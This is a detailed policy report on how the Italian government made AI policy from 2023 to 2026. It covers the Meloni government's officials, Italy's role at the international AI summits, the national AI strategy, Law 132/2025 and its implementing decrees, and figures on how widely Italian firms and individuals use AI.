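# Italy's government and AI policy, 2023–2026: the summits, the national strategy and the national AI law

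## Who makes AI policy in Rome

Italy belongs to the European Union, so most of the rules that govern artificial intelligence (AI) there come from Brussels. The government of Giorgia Meloni, prime minister since October 2022, added a national strategy in 2024, a national AI law in September 2025 (Law 132/2025), and two decrees on enforcement, policing and liability in the autumn of 2026. Meloni and her colleagues have also represented Italy at the international AI summits that began at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023.

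Italy has no digital ministry. The Presidency of the Council, the prime minister's office, handles AI policy, and a few people there do most of the work.

### Meloni and Butti

Italy's prime minister has been responsible for "technological innovation and digital transition" since a decree-law of March 2021, which also set up an interministerial committee on the subject, according to an order of the Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri (2021). The prime minister can delegate this responsibility. Mario Draghi, Meloni's predecessor, delegated it to a full minister, while Meloni chose an undersecretary, one rank lower. She picked Alessio Butti, one of 39 undersecretaries the government appointed on 31 October 2022, according to the builders' association ANCE's copy of the official list, *Nomina del Sottosegretari di Stato* (2022).

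As an undersecretary, Butti has no vote in the Council of Ministers, the Italian cabinet. He exercises functions of the prime minister under a delegation dated 25 November 2022. Under its second article, cited in a later decree of the Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri (2025), he works through the Department for Digital Transformation, an office of the Presidency. Anything that needs the force of law goes to the Council of Ministers, which Meloni chairs. She and Justice Minister Carlo Nordio also put their names to the AI bill, as the title page of the Senato della Repubblica's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025) shows.

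Butti belongs to Brothers of Italy, Meloni's party. He was born in 1964 and first entered parliament in 1992. He belonged to the same succession of right-wing parties as she did, four of which are listed in the Wikipedia entry *Alessio Butti*. He has sat in the Senate since 2022. He was still speaking as undersecretary on 26 November 2026, and a month earlier he described the policies of "the Meloni government" as current.

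### Butti's stated approach

On 10 June 2026, the cabinet gave its first approval to the two AI decrees. "AI serves the Republic and does not replace the Republic," Butti said. Federica Meta, who edits the trade paper CorCom, put the quotation at the top of her report, *Intelligenza artificiale, il governo vara la cornice italiana* (2026). The official communiqué, reproduced in ANCE's *Consiglio dei Ministri n. 177 del 10 giugno* (2026), described the decrees as in harmony with Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, on the ground that technology must not replace human conscience and responsibility.

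Eight days later, Butti told the first meeting of a new committee on the national strategy that Italy was showing that a country can compete on world markets without giving up the protection of the person (Radiocor, *Governo*). On 26 June he said the European Commission had recently recognised Italy's "enormous steps forward" (Adnkronos, *Innovazione, Butti*, 2026). He went further in *Butti e l'Italia che progredisce nel segno dell'IA* (Caruso, 2026), saying the EU had singled Italy out as the first to build a national system of AI governance. The decree that would give the Italian authorities their powers was still a draft on that date, so Italy could at most have been the first to design such a system.

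His autumn remarks are harder to reconcile. In Naples on 24 October, he said that technology needs rules, laws and sanctions so that everyone knows what they may and may not do with it, according to Adnkronos' *Innovazione, Butti* (2026). In Rome on 26 November, he said that rules on AI risk going out of date before anyone has approved them, and that the government had therefore chosen "fewer rules, more vision", according to Adnkronos' *Butti*. Perhaps he meant broad principles that can outlast a given technology, but "fewer rules" does not obviously describe his government's record. By then it had added a national law and two decrees to the European regulation, and one of those decrees created a new crime in the penal code.

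His brief also extends beyond AI. On 11 November he announced a national data-centre strategy in il Giornale's *Alessio Butti* (2026). The strategy will sort data centres into three classes and involve local communities.

### Mantovano, Urso and the interministerial committee

A second undersecretary at the Presidency, the former magistrate Alfredo Mantovano, matters nearly as much. A communiqué of the Consiglio dei Ministri (2025) lists him as secretary to the Council of Ministers. Meloni has also delegated responsibility for the intelligence services and cybersecurity to him. Under the decree-law on cybersecurity (Italian government, 2021), such a delegate must keep the prime minister constantly informed, and the prime minister can issue directives or take back any of the functions at any time.

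Because of this split, the two agencies that now enforce the AI rules answer to the prime minister through different officials, the digital agency through Butti and the cybersecurity agency through Mantovano.

Mantovano announced the two decrees on 10 June 2026. He said that they and Law 132/2025 made Italy "the first nation" to have comprehensive national rules on AI (Radiocor, *AI*). This is wrong worldwide, since South Korea's parliament passed a general AI law in December 2024, but the claim is better supported within the EU. The law firm A&O Shearman also calls Italy the first member state with a comprehensive law of this kind (*Law No. 132 of September 23, 2025*).

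Adolfo Urso became enterprise minister when the government took office in October 2022. His ministry, formally the Ministry of Enterprises and Made in Italy, runs industrial policy and business incentives. Law 132/2025 requires the Department to consult the enterprise minister on these two areas when it prepares the AI strategy, which amounts to a right to comment. The ministry also has an official on the strategy committee that started work in June 2026.

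These offices meet in the interministerial committee on the digital transition (Comitato interministeriale per la transizione digitale, CITD). The committee is responsible for updating the national AI strategy every two years with the Department's support, according to A&O Shearman. Butti presided over its meeting of 26 November 2025, according to the committee's minutes. Tommaso Foti, the minister for European affairs, attended in person. The enterprise ministry sent its deputy minister, Valentino Valentini, and the transport and interior ministries sent undersecretaries. By law, the holder of the cybersecurity delegation also has a seat on the committee.

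### Three authorities before 2025

AgID, the Agency for Digital Italy, dates from 2012. It wrote the technical rules for digital public services and oversaw the national digital identity system, under the direction of the prime minister or a delegate. It was already involved in AI policy. In November 2023 it announced a committee of experts to update the national strategy (AgID, *Intelligenza Artificiale*, 2023). Its director general also set the rules for how the technical secretariat would work, according to a decree of the Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri (2026).

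The Draghi government created the National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) in 2021, under the prime minister's authority, to protect the networks of the state and of essential services such as energy and transport. ACN coordinated the response to cyberattacks and inspected operators' security, but it did not normally regulate products for sale.

The Garante, the data protection authority, is the oldest of the three and has enforced privacy law since 1997. Unlike the other two, it has four members elected by parliament, and the government cannot instruct them. It was also the only one of the three to have acted against an AI company before 2025. In the spring of 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, which took ChatGPT offline in Italy for about a month.

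### The AI Act and its new dates

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies directly in every member state. It sorts AI by how much harm a use could do. The amended text, which a law firm has marked up in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), works in tiers:

- Prohibited practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour.
- High-risk systems, which may go on sale only if the provider manages the risks, keeps technical documentation and makes human oversight possible. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, among them hiring and credit scoring. Annex I covers AI inside products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.
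- Systems that owe the public transparency: a chatbot's users must learn that they are dealing with a machine, and deepfakes need a label.
- Everything else, with almost no specific duties.

General-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, have a separate set of rules, and there the European Commission does the enforcing.

National authorities do most of the enforcement for the rest of the AI Act. Each state must name at least one notifying authority, which approves and monitors the bodies that certify AI systems, and at least one market surveillance authority, which inspects the systems. Studio Cataldi's *L'attuazione italiana dell'AI Act* describes how Italy gave the notifying role to AgID and market surveillance to ACN, with some sectors going to the Garante and the financial supervisors. Law 132/2025, which names these authorities, took effect on 10 October 2025, about ten weeks after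 the EU's deadline of 2 August.

Other countries were late as well, which contributed to the EU's decision to postpone some of the Act's deadlines. It did so in July 2026 through an amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The second recital attributes the heavier-than-expected compliance burden to technical standards that were not ready and to member states' slowness in setting up their supervisory and certification systems. The high-risk duties for Annex III uses, originally due on 2 August 2026, now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for Annex I products from 2 August 2028. Older high-risk systems meant for public authorities have until 2 August 2030.

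The amendment appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline (Fabi, 2026, *AI Act dal 2 agosto 2026, obblighi in vigore e rinvii*). The first bans have applied since February 2025 and the transparency rules since 2 August 2026, as originally scheduled. A new ban on AI systems for making child abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026. The Italian authorities therefore already have work to do, but the largest part, checking high-risk systems, is a year away.

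### How a legislative decree becomes law

Italian governments can make law through decree-laws and legislative decrees, as well as through ordinary statutes. A decree-law is for emergencies. It takes effect at once and lapses unless parliament converts it into a statute within 60 days. For example, the cabinet adopted one on public administration and civil protection on 4 August 2026 (ANCE, *Consiglio dei Ministri n. 185 del 4 agosto 2026*, 2026). A legislative decree requires parliament to act first. Under Article 76 of the Constitution, parliament may delegate its lawmaking power to the government only for a defined subject and a limited time, and it must set guiding principles. If the government departs from those principles, the Constitutional Court can strike the decree down.

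The two AI decrees of 2026 are of this second kind. Parliament granted the power to issue them in Article 24 of Law 132/2025, *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* ("Provisions and delegations to the government on artificial intelligence"; Italian Parliament, 2025). The government had twelve months from 10 October 2025 to use it. The government had also written the bill, so it proposed the terms of its own mandate, but both chambers voted on them and the Chamber of Deputies amended the text.

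As a first step, the Council of Ministers gave preliminary approval to two draft implementing decrees on 10 June 2026, eight months into the twelve-month period. One draft covered the authorities' powers, sanctions, testing environments and training, and the other covered police use of AI and criminal and civil liability. Neither draft was final (Technology's Legal Edge, *Italian government gives initial approval to national implementing decrees*, 2026).

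The policing draft then went to parliament for an opinion as government act no. 418, the Italian government's *Adeguamento della normativa nazionale alle disposizioni del regolamento (UE) 2024/1689* (2026). Parliamentary committees can comment on the text and ask for changes, but they cannot amend or block it. The regions and local governments gave their opinion on 20 July at an extraordinary session of the Unified Conference, the body where they meet the state. Their opinion on the policing draft covered only its first and third titles, according to Regione Emilia-Romagna's *Esiti Conferenza Unificata* (2026). In the adopted decree, the second title contains the rules on crime and damages.

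On 4 August, 55 days after the first vote, the cabinet gave final approval to both decrees. Italpress' *Ok del Cdm al decreto legislativo sull'IA, 100 milioni per la formazione* (2026) led with the €100 million that one of them allocates to teacher training. A decree then needs the signature of the President of the Republic and publication in the Official Gazette, and it normally takes effect 15 days after publication. The policing decree, no. 160/2026, was published on 15 September and took effect on 30 September, as NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026) reported. The decree on the authorities, no. 179/2026, is dated 7 October, three days before the delegation expired.

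### Timeline, November 2023 to October 2026

- **1–2 November 2023:** Governments meet at Bletchley Park for the first AI safety summit.
- **9 November 2023:** Butti attends the launch of the expert committee on Italy's AI strategy.
- **23 April 2024:** The Council of Ministers approves the AI bill.
- **21–22 May 2024:** South Korea co-hosts the second AI summit, in Seoul.
- **13–15 June 2024:** Meloni hosts the G7 leaders in Apulia, with AI on the agenda.
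- **July 2024:** Italy publishes its AI strategy for 2024–2026.
- **1 August 2024:** The AI Act enters into force.
- **15 October 2024:** Butti hosts the G7 digital ministers at Cernobbio, on Lake Como.
- **10–11 February 2025:** France hosts the third AI summit, in Paris.
- **20 March 2025:** The Senate passes the AI bill.
- **25 June 2025:** The Chamber of Deputies passes it with changes.
- **2 August 2025:** The EU deadline for naming national AI authorities expires.
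- **17 September 2025:** The Senate gives the bill its final vote.
- **10 October 2025:** Law 132/2025 takes effect.
- **February 2026:** India hosts the fourth AI summit, in New Delhi.
- **10 June 2026:** The Council of Ministers gives preliminary approval to two AI decrees.
- **18 June 2026:** A new 13-member committee starts work on updating the strategy.
- **20 July 2026:** The Unified Conference takes up the policing decree.
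- **27 July 2026:** The EU's postponement of the high-risk duties takes effect.
- **4 August 2026:** The Council of Ministers gives both decrees final approval.
- **30 September 2026:** Decree 160/2026, on policing and liability, takes effect.
- **23 October 2026:** Decree 179/2026, on the authorities and their powers, takes effect.

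## Speaking for Italy at the AI summits

Italy has signed the closing texts of all four international AI summits held since November 2023. These political documents have no legal force. Their most specific promises concern the testing of advanced models, and Italy has done little on its own to fulfill them.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Britain called the first summit to discuss "frontier" AI, the most capable general-purpose models at the time. Urso, the enterprise minister, represented Italy on 1 November, and Meloni joined him on the second day. He was scheduled to attend sessions on the misuse of AI models and on what policymakers could do about it, according to Decode39's *AI, innovation and industry. Urso in London (waiting for Meloni)*.

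Urso asked for binding rules on complex AI systems, Business24 reported. He wanted the rules to ensure that risks are analysed in advance and to settle who is responsible for what. He said some systems had already shown abilities that surprised their developers. He also praised the decision by Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, to found a national AI safety institute. Two days earlier, under Japan's presidency, the G7 group of seven large advanced economies had approved a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. Urso promised that Italy, which would hold the presidency next, would propose a "leap in quality".

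The second day was smaller and mostly closed to the press. AFP's *Political and tech leaders tackle AI safety at inaugural summit* (2023) reports that Meloni joined US Vice President Kamala Harris, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and UN Secretary-General António Guterres, and that Britain had not invited China that day. France and Germany sent ministers. Meloni was the only prime minister from an EU country, according to Decode39's *Meloni vows to address AI ethics as Italy takes G-7 lead*.

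No official full text of her address seems to be public. The longest quotations are in Il Globo, and Italynews.online's *Italy to host AI conference during G7 Presidency* attributes them to her speech to the summit. She talked mostly about work, saying that without rules, AI could leave more and more people without a role in the labour market, with serious consequences for the distribution of wealth. She also listed as risks opaque decisions, discrimination, intrusions into private life and the use of language models to make weapons or mount cyberattacks. She promised a conference in Rome during Italy's G7 presidency, where scholars, managers and experts would discuss how AI could help workers instead of replacing them.

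A week later she explained her reasoning to her ministers in Rome, in a speech that Decode39 summarised. She said that when earlier machines replaced physical labour, people moved into intellectual work, but that AI threatens this work too, exposing even highly skilled people. She compared the likely result to globalisation, which in her view had concentrated wealth and impoverished the middle class. She added that AI moves faster than politics can follow, and that fakes would make it harder to keep foreign interference out of elections.

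Very little of this appears in the text she had come to Bletchley to support, the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It mentions employment once, in a list of areas where AI is already in use, and does not mention job losses. It mainly warns that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", through deliberate misuse or because people lose control of them. Italy, 27 other countries and the EU resolved to study these risks together and develop policies for them, while accepting that national approaches may differ.

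In a second document, which went further, ten countries, including Italy, agreed with the EU and leading AI companies to cooperate on testing new models before and after release. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that the governments also planned, "depending on their circumstances", to invest in public bodies able to do such tests. That qualification allows a government to do nothing, but the plan is still the closest Italy came to accepting a concrete task at the summit.

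Meloni also met Sunak. The Italian Government's *President Meloni meets with Prime Minister Sunak at AI Safety Summit* (2023) begins with the Middle East and migration and ends with a promise to make AI a central theme of Italy's G7 presidency. The UK Government's *PM meeting with Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni* (2023) begins with AI and reports that Sunak offered to support Italy's G7 agenda on it.

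### Self-regulation in Brussels

While Urso was in England asking for binding rules, EU negotiators were in the last weeks of bargaining over the AI Act. The hardest question was what to do about foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build their products. The European Parliament wanted to impose legal duties on the companies that make these models.

Urso had hosted the German and French economy ministers, Robert Habeck and Bruno Le Maire, in Rome on 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit. In a joint statement, reproduced in the Italian Embassy in Paris's *Italia, Germania e Francia rafforzano la cooperazione sull’intelligenza artificiale*, the three ministers called for "innovation-friendly" regulation with less red tape. Habeck said he agreed closely with the other two on this, including on general-purpose AI, and that rules should apply where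 specific uses of AI create risks.

In mid-November the three governments turned this into a joint negotiating paper. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models. Developers would publish model cards, technical summaries of what a model can do, how it works and what its limits are. There would be no sanctions at first, though the EU could add them later if companies broke the codes.

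The governments' main argument was that risk comes from how people use AI, not from the technology itself. The same model can draft a recipe or screen job applicants, and only the second use needs close control. They also objected to "un-tested norms" because there was no agreed method for measuring whether a model was dangerous, so a statute might lock bad tests into law. They had an industrial motive as well. France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha were young companies trying to compete with far richer American ones. Italy had no comparable developer, so its interest lay more in its alliance with Paris and Berlin and in cheap access to models for its many small firms.

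One good objection is that a law covering only the use of AI makes those small firms legally responsible for flaws they can neither find nor fix. A company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model, for example, cannot see how the developer trained it. Another objection is that some models are dangerous whatever their intended use. A model that can help someone write malware is a risk as soon as it is available. Critics also doubted that companies would keep following a code without penalties once doing so became expensive.

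The second objection seems the strongest, partly because Urso himself had supplied the evidence for it. If developers cannot predict what their systems will be able to do, somebody has to examine the model before anyone builds on it. His defenders could answer that he was consistent, because he had asked for binding rules on "systems", and the AI Act regulates finished systems separately from the models inside them. But the testing agreement that Meloni joined on 2 November was about models.

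The trio won only part of what it wanted. Under the December 2023 compromise, every maker of a general-purpose model must document it, and the makers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The compromise kept codes of practice as a way for companies to show they comply with the law. All 27 governments, including Italy's, approved the text in February 2024.

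### Seoul and the G7 presidency, 2024

South Korea and Britain held the leaders' session of the next summit online on 21 May 2024, and Meloni sent a video message. The Italian Government's *President Meloni’s video message to the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) has the full text and is the best single source for her views. She repeated the argument about intellectual work and warned that middle classes "could disappear". On power between states, she added that AI gives an advantage to whoever controls it, and that both the race for that advantage and the gap it creates can lead to conflict. She therefore wanted global governance that still respects national differences.

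She also said that Bletchley had produced "agreed safety tests for enterprises", but the governments there had only agreed to work towards shared methods and to develop common standards "in due course".

Italy signed three texts in Seoul. Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement the next day, according to the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The third text, an annex to the leaders' declaration, covers the science of AI safety. In it, the leaders praised the new public AI safety institutes and stated a "shared ambition" to link them in an international network (AI Seoul Summit, 2024). Possible joint work included sharing information about models, monitoring incidents and building common tests. As at Bletchley, each government could decide how much of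 this to do.

Three weeks later Meloni hosted the G7 leaders in Apulia. She had invited Pope Francis to the session on AI, and he became the first pope to take part in a G7 summit. In his address, the Holy See's *Uno strumento affascinante e tremendo* (2024), he called AI an extremely powerful tool and traced it to humans' God-given creativity. He asked the leaders to leave decisions about people's lives to humans and to ban lethal autonomous weapons, saying that no machine should ever choose to kill a person. The G7 did not adopt such a ban, but the Pope's visit gave Meloni's "human-centred" language an authority that a communiqué could not have given it.

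The practical results of the presidency were modest, and there were four main ones:

- **Work.** The G7 labour ministers, meeting in Cagliari in September, adopted an action plan on AI in the workplace. Meloni had announced a plan of this kind in her Seoul message, which did not mention the Rome conference she had promised at Bletchley.
- **Companies.** The G7 backed a common questionnaire, run by the OECD, on which developers report how they follow the 2023 code of conduct. This is the closest thing to Urso's leap in quality. It makes companies easier to compare, but answering is voluntary.
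- **Public administration.** The digital ministers, whom Butti hosted at Cernobbio in October, received a toolkit on using AI in government.
- **Africa.** Italy and the United Nations Development Programme created the AI Hub for Sustainable Development in Rome, to help African companies adopt and build AI.

In September 2024 Meloni told the UN General Assembly that Italy had put AI at the centre of its G7 presidency to help shape global governance, according to the United Nations copy of her speech. Judged by the attention given to AI, she kept her promise to Sunak, but none of the four results places any obligation on companies.

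### Paris, February 2025

Meloni did not attend the third summit. Urso represented Italy, which signed the final statement (La Voce di New York, 2025). The list of signatories in the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive pour la population* (2025) includes Italy but not the United States or Britain. US Vice President JD Vance warned in his speech that heavy regulation could stifle the industry. Italy sided with France, Germany and the Commission rather than with the United States and Britain, the two governments to which Meloni had been closest on AI at Bletchley.

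Signing the statement committed Italy to little, since the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) classes it as a non-binding instrument. Italy also held back from the one new venture that might have required a contribution, a platform and incubator for "public interest AI". When the member states approved the EU's endorsement of the statement, Italy alone attached a note, explaining that it would decide later whether to join because "not enough details" were available (Council of the European Union, *End of Written Procedure*, 2025). Germany, Finland and Slovenia joined France as founding members, along with five countries outside the EU. Italy's caution may have been reasonable, given how vaguely the statement describes the project.

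Urso's speech presented Europe as a "third way" between the United States and China, according to Prima Pagina News' *Parigi* (2025). He said, much as he had in Rome in 2023, that rules were not enough without tools to attract investment. He also said that Italy's AI bill anticipated the AI Act, but the Act had been in force for six months and the bill was still waiting for its first vote in the Senate. He ranked the Da Vinci supercomputer in Genoa third in the world, but in the TOP500 list of November 2024, the standard ranking of the time, an American machine was third and Italy's best, owned by the energy company Eni, was fifth.

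Unlike the Bletchley Declaration, the Paris statement addressed Meloni's favourite subject, AI's effect on jobs, and its signatories supported a network of observatories to study it. Meloni was in Rome at the time, telling a trade union assembly that more and more workers risked becoming unnecessary. According to La Voce di New York, she proposed a very large retraining programme so that people could do the same jobs in a different way. Retraining suits a future in which AI changes tasks, but it is a weaker answer to the future she had described in Seoul, where AI replaces the intellect itself and it is unclear what people would retrain for.

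### New Delhi and the proposals of 2026

Urso led the delegation again in February 2026, on Meloni's behalf. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar and AI ethicist whom Meloni had thanked in her 2023 Rome speech for his work, accompanied him. Urso called for global governance and presented Italy's national law and strategy, according to the Embassy of Italy in New Delhi's *Hon’ble Minister of Industry and Research, Adolfo Urso, participation in the AI* (2026).

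Italy endorsed the closing declaration, as did the United States, Britain, China and Russia. The declaration was easy for them all to accept because in it the participants mostly "take note" of initiatives that it describes as voluntary (AI Impact Summit, 2026). Fortune (2026) called the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments".

Italy's own contribution was a letter of intent, also non-binding, with India and Kenya to develop AI infrastructure in Africa, including voice systems in African languages. The AI Hub signed for Italy, which shows that the G7 project had continued after Italy's presidency. According to the embassy, the Hub is offering more than 1.5 million computing hours over three years, already available to 130 African start-ups, or about 11,500 hours each. If one hour means one hour on a single AI chip, each start-up gets less than half of one chip's time over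 the three years. This is enough to adapt an existing model or run a small service, but not to train a large model from scratch.

In June 2026 a foreign ministry official said that Italy would join Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI supply chains, despite a row between Meloni and President Donald Trump, according to Reuters' *Italy to join US-led Pax Silica AI initiative despite Trump row* (2026). But Meloni also kept calling for worldwide rules. In September, Euronews' *Meloni su intelligenza artificiale* (2026) reported that she had raised the matter at the G7 before Anthropic, the American AI company, issued its own warning. It quoted her as wanting "rules and a moral compass".

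Britain has since offered Meloni a way to pursue her aims on AI. Santucci (2026), in *Burnham cambia rotta sull'AI. Ora punta a un accordo globale al G20*, reported on 4 December that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use the G20, the wider group of large economies, to agree international standards for AI, in what he calls the Manchester Compact. Rome does not seem to have taken a public position on it. Meloni and Burnham had met in Dublin on 12 November, and the Italian account in Radiocor's *Italia-Uk* covers defence, Ukraine and migration but does not mention AI. Burnham only set out the plan at the end of that month, so the omission is weak evidence of Italian indifference.

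### Testing and security

Italy has no publicly known counterpart to the British institute that Urso praised in 2023. The AI centre in Turin, for which he announced €20 million a year that autumn, works on industrial uses. ACN's new supervisory role excludes general-purpose models, which the European Commission supervises.

The network planned in Seoul held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Italy had signed the statement of intent but did not join as a separate member, and neither did Germany. Both took part through the EU, which is represented by the Commission's AI Office.

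There is a reasonable case for this arrangement. Testing frontier models takes scarce specialists and a lot of computing power, and the AI Office has legal powers over developers that an Italian institute would lack. The Bletchley text also asked governments to see to the testing of models "developed within their countries", and Italy makes none of the leading ones. But France, also an EU member, set up its own national institute in early 2025. The lack of one in Italy is a considerable gap for a prime minister who calls AI the greatest challenge of the age, because a government without its own testers depends on others to tell it what a new model can do, including on matters of national security, which the EU treaties leave to each state.

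ACN joined one international effort in its own right when it signed guidelines on secure AI development in late November 2023. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its American counterpart led the work, and agencies from 18 countries endorsed the result. The guidelines cover the design, development, deployment and operation of AI systems, with advice such as checking the origin of outside components and planning for incidents. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Italy* describes them as recommended reading for developers, data scientists and managers. ACN's signature created no duty for Italian companies. The guidelines help developers protect AI systems from attackers but do not assess whether the systems themselves are dangerous, which was the concern at Bletchley.

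## Writing the national strategy and passing the national law

In the autumn of 2023, while Urso was preparing for Bletchley, Butti assembled a group of experts to rewrite Italy's AI strategy. The interministerial committee had decided on the rewrite on 6 July, and a decree of 13 October set up the group, according to the Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri. The group's fourteen members worked under Gianluigi Greco, a computer scientist at the University of Calabria, with AgID as their secretariat. AgID announced the new strategy on 22 July 2024.

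The cabinet had approved its AI bill three months earlier, so the two projects overlapped. Butti later told Astorri, in *Ora un campione italiano dell'intelligenza artificiale*, that a good part of the experts' work had gone into the bill.

### The 2024–2026 strategy

The previous plan covered 2022–2024 and dated from Draghi's government. It had six objectives, eleven priority sectors and three areas of intervention, according to Docs Italia, a government documentation site. It came out a year before ChatGPT, and the experts cited the arrival of generative AI as one of their main reasons for starting again.

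AgID's *Strategia italiana per l'intelligenza artificiale 2024-2026* describes Italy as strong in AI research but weak in using AI. Italy ranked seventh in the world for AI publications in 2022, but only 15% of its small and medium-sized firms had started an AI pilot project that year. Italy also came last in the EU for its share of graduates in information technology.

The experts proposed 24 actions in four areas. For research, they wanted Italian large models, more basic science and permanent jobs for researchers on temporary contracts. Public offices would get guidelines on adopting, buying and developing AI. Small firms would get shared industrial laboratories and "facilitators" to help them adopt AI, and start-ups would get support. Training would run from schools to a national doctorate and include retraining for workers.

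The strategy's outlook on jobs was much calmer than Meloni's had been in Seoul two months earlier. The experts said catastrophic long-run scenarios were probably unreliable and expected new occupations to replace existing ones.

To carry out the plan, the experts wanted a foundation under the direct control of the Presidency of the Council. It would manage a dedicated fund, keep a national register of datasets and models, and check progress against a target for each action. The proposal did not specify the size of the fund, although the experts knew that money would be a problem. EU recovery funds had paid for many of the new research posts, and the experts expected the system to become unsustainable once that money ran out. They pointed to Germany, which had earmarked €500 million for 150 AI professorships in 2024 alone.

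Il Sole 24 Ore's *The 2024-2026 Strategy* reported that the plan also called for a purpose-built supervisory agency. In Law 132/2025, Parliament instead gave supervision to existing agencies and made the Department for Digital Transformation responsible for coordinating and monitoring the strategy.

### AI use since 2024

The best measure of progress among companies is a survey of firms with at least ten employees by Istat, the national statistics office. The Italian figures below come from three Istat reports titled *Imprese e ICT*, one published in 2023 and the others in January and December 2025. The EU averages up to 2024 also come from Istat, and the last one comes from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office.

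| Year | Italian firms using AI | EU average | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 6.2% | 7.6% | 1.4 |
| 2023 | 5.0% | 8.0% | 3.0 |
| 2024 | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3 |
| 2025 | 16.4% | 20.0% | 3.6 |

AI use among Italian firms doubled in a year, while the EU average rose by about half. This only returned Italy to roughly four-fifths of the European rate, where it had been in 2021. Italy still ranked 18th in the EU, and the South remained behind the rest of the country, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, usage among enterprises doubles*. More than half of large firms used AI, so most of the remaining gap is among small ones.

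It is hard to know how much credit the strategy deserves, because AI use was rising quickly across Europe as generative tools spread, and the foundation and fund that were supposed to drive the strategy did not exist. Results against the experts' own targets would be a better test than national averages, but none seem to be public.

Nearly 60% of the firms that considered AI in 2025 but did not adopt it cited a shortage of skills, the most common obstacle, up from 55.1% in 2023. Reuters' *Italian firms using AI double in a year but still small minority* (2025) lists the next most common reasons as unclear regulation (47.3%), data protection (43.2%) and cost (43.0%), though it applies the skills figure too broadly, to all firms without AI.

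Individuals are further behind than companies. Istat found that 19.9% of Italians aged 16 to 74 used AI tools in 2025, against a European average of 32.7%, Reuters reported in April 2026. Only Romania had a lower figure. Italy has the oldest population in the EU, which probably explains part of the gap.

In Caruso's June 2026 article, Butti instead based his claim of European recognition on the Commission's 2026 Digital Decade report, part of a yearly review of progress towards the EU's digital targets for 2030. Those targets also cover broadband, digital identity and online public services, so a country can do well on them and still trail on AI. The target for companies is that 75% should use cloud computing, data analytics or AI, so a firm can count towards it without using AI.

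### From bill to law

The April 2024 bill covered five subjects: the national strategy, the authorities, the promotion of AI, copyright and criminal penalties. According to Business24, the government argued that the bill would accompany the AI Act in areas that belong to national law and would not overlap with it.

The bill reached the Senate on 20 May 2024 and progressed slowly. According to the record the Italian Parliament printed with the law, the two committees in charge discussed it twice in June, not again until late October, and then not at all from 27 November to 11 March 2025. In November 2024 the European Commission asked for changes to bring the text closer to the AI Act.

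The Senate removed a rule on labelling AI-made content, which the AI Act already covers. It also added what is now Article 3(5), under which the law creates no duties for AI systems and general-purpose models beyond those in the AI Act. A third change required AI systems for public use to run on servers in Italy, but the Chamber of Deputies deleted it in June 2025. Article 5 has a softer version that lets public buyers favour suppliers that keep strategic data in Italian data centres.

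Because the Chamber had amended the text, the Senate had to vote again. It passed the bill on 17 September 2025 by 77 votes to 55, with two abstentions. The Democratic Party and the Five Star Movement, the largest opposition parties, voted against it. They objected mainly to the lack of money and to the choice of government agencies as supervisors.

The law's text supports the complaint about money. Article 27 rules out any new cost to the public finances except €300,000 a year in 2025 and 2026 for AI experiments in the foreign ministry's services. All other public bodies, including the courts and the national health agency, must carry out the law with existing staff and budgets.

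### What the law adds to the AI Act

The AI Act mostly regulates AI as a product. Law 132/2025 has more to do with the people who use it, and four of its articles apply the same principle, that AI may advise but a person must decide:

- **Health (Article 7):** Doctors keep every decision on diagnosis and treatment, and patients have a right to know when AI is in use.
- **Professions (Article 13):** Lawyers, accountants and other professionals may use AI only for supporting tasks. Their own intellectual work must prevail, and they must tell clients in plain language which systems they use.
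- **Public offices (Article 14):** The official remains solely responsible for any decision made with AI's help.
- **Courts (Article 15):** Judges alone interpret the law, weigh the facts and evidence, and rule. Until the AI Act applies in full, ordinary courts need the justice ministry's permission even to test an AI system.

Article 13's rule for professionals will be the hardest to apply because the law does not define "prevail". If a model drafts a contract in a minute and a lawyer spends an hour checking it, the lawyer has done most of the work by time but little of the writing. The article sets no penalty of its own, so the question may first come up in a dispute over fees or negligence.

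Article 13 is also hard to reconcile with the promise of no new duties. It requires a lawyer to tell a client about an ordinary drafting tool, which the AI Act does not. The lawyer has to comply even if, as the government could argue, the duty falls on the profession and not on the AI system.

The law changes less for employees. Article 11 requires employers to tell workers about the use of AI, but it refers for the details to a 1997 decree that already required employers to disclose certain automated systems. Article 12 creates a new observatory at the labour ministry to study AI's effect on jobs and write a strategy for using AI at work, separate from the national AI strategy. Italpress' *Intelligenza artificiale e lavoro, approvate la Strategia 2027-2029 e le Linee guida* (2026) reported on 6 December that the observatory's steering committee had approved a strategy for 2027–2029.

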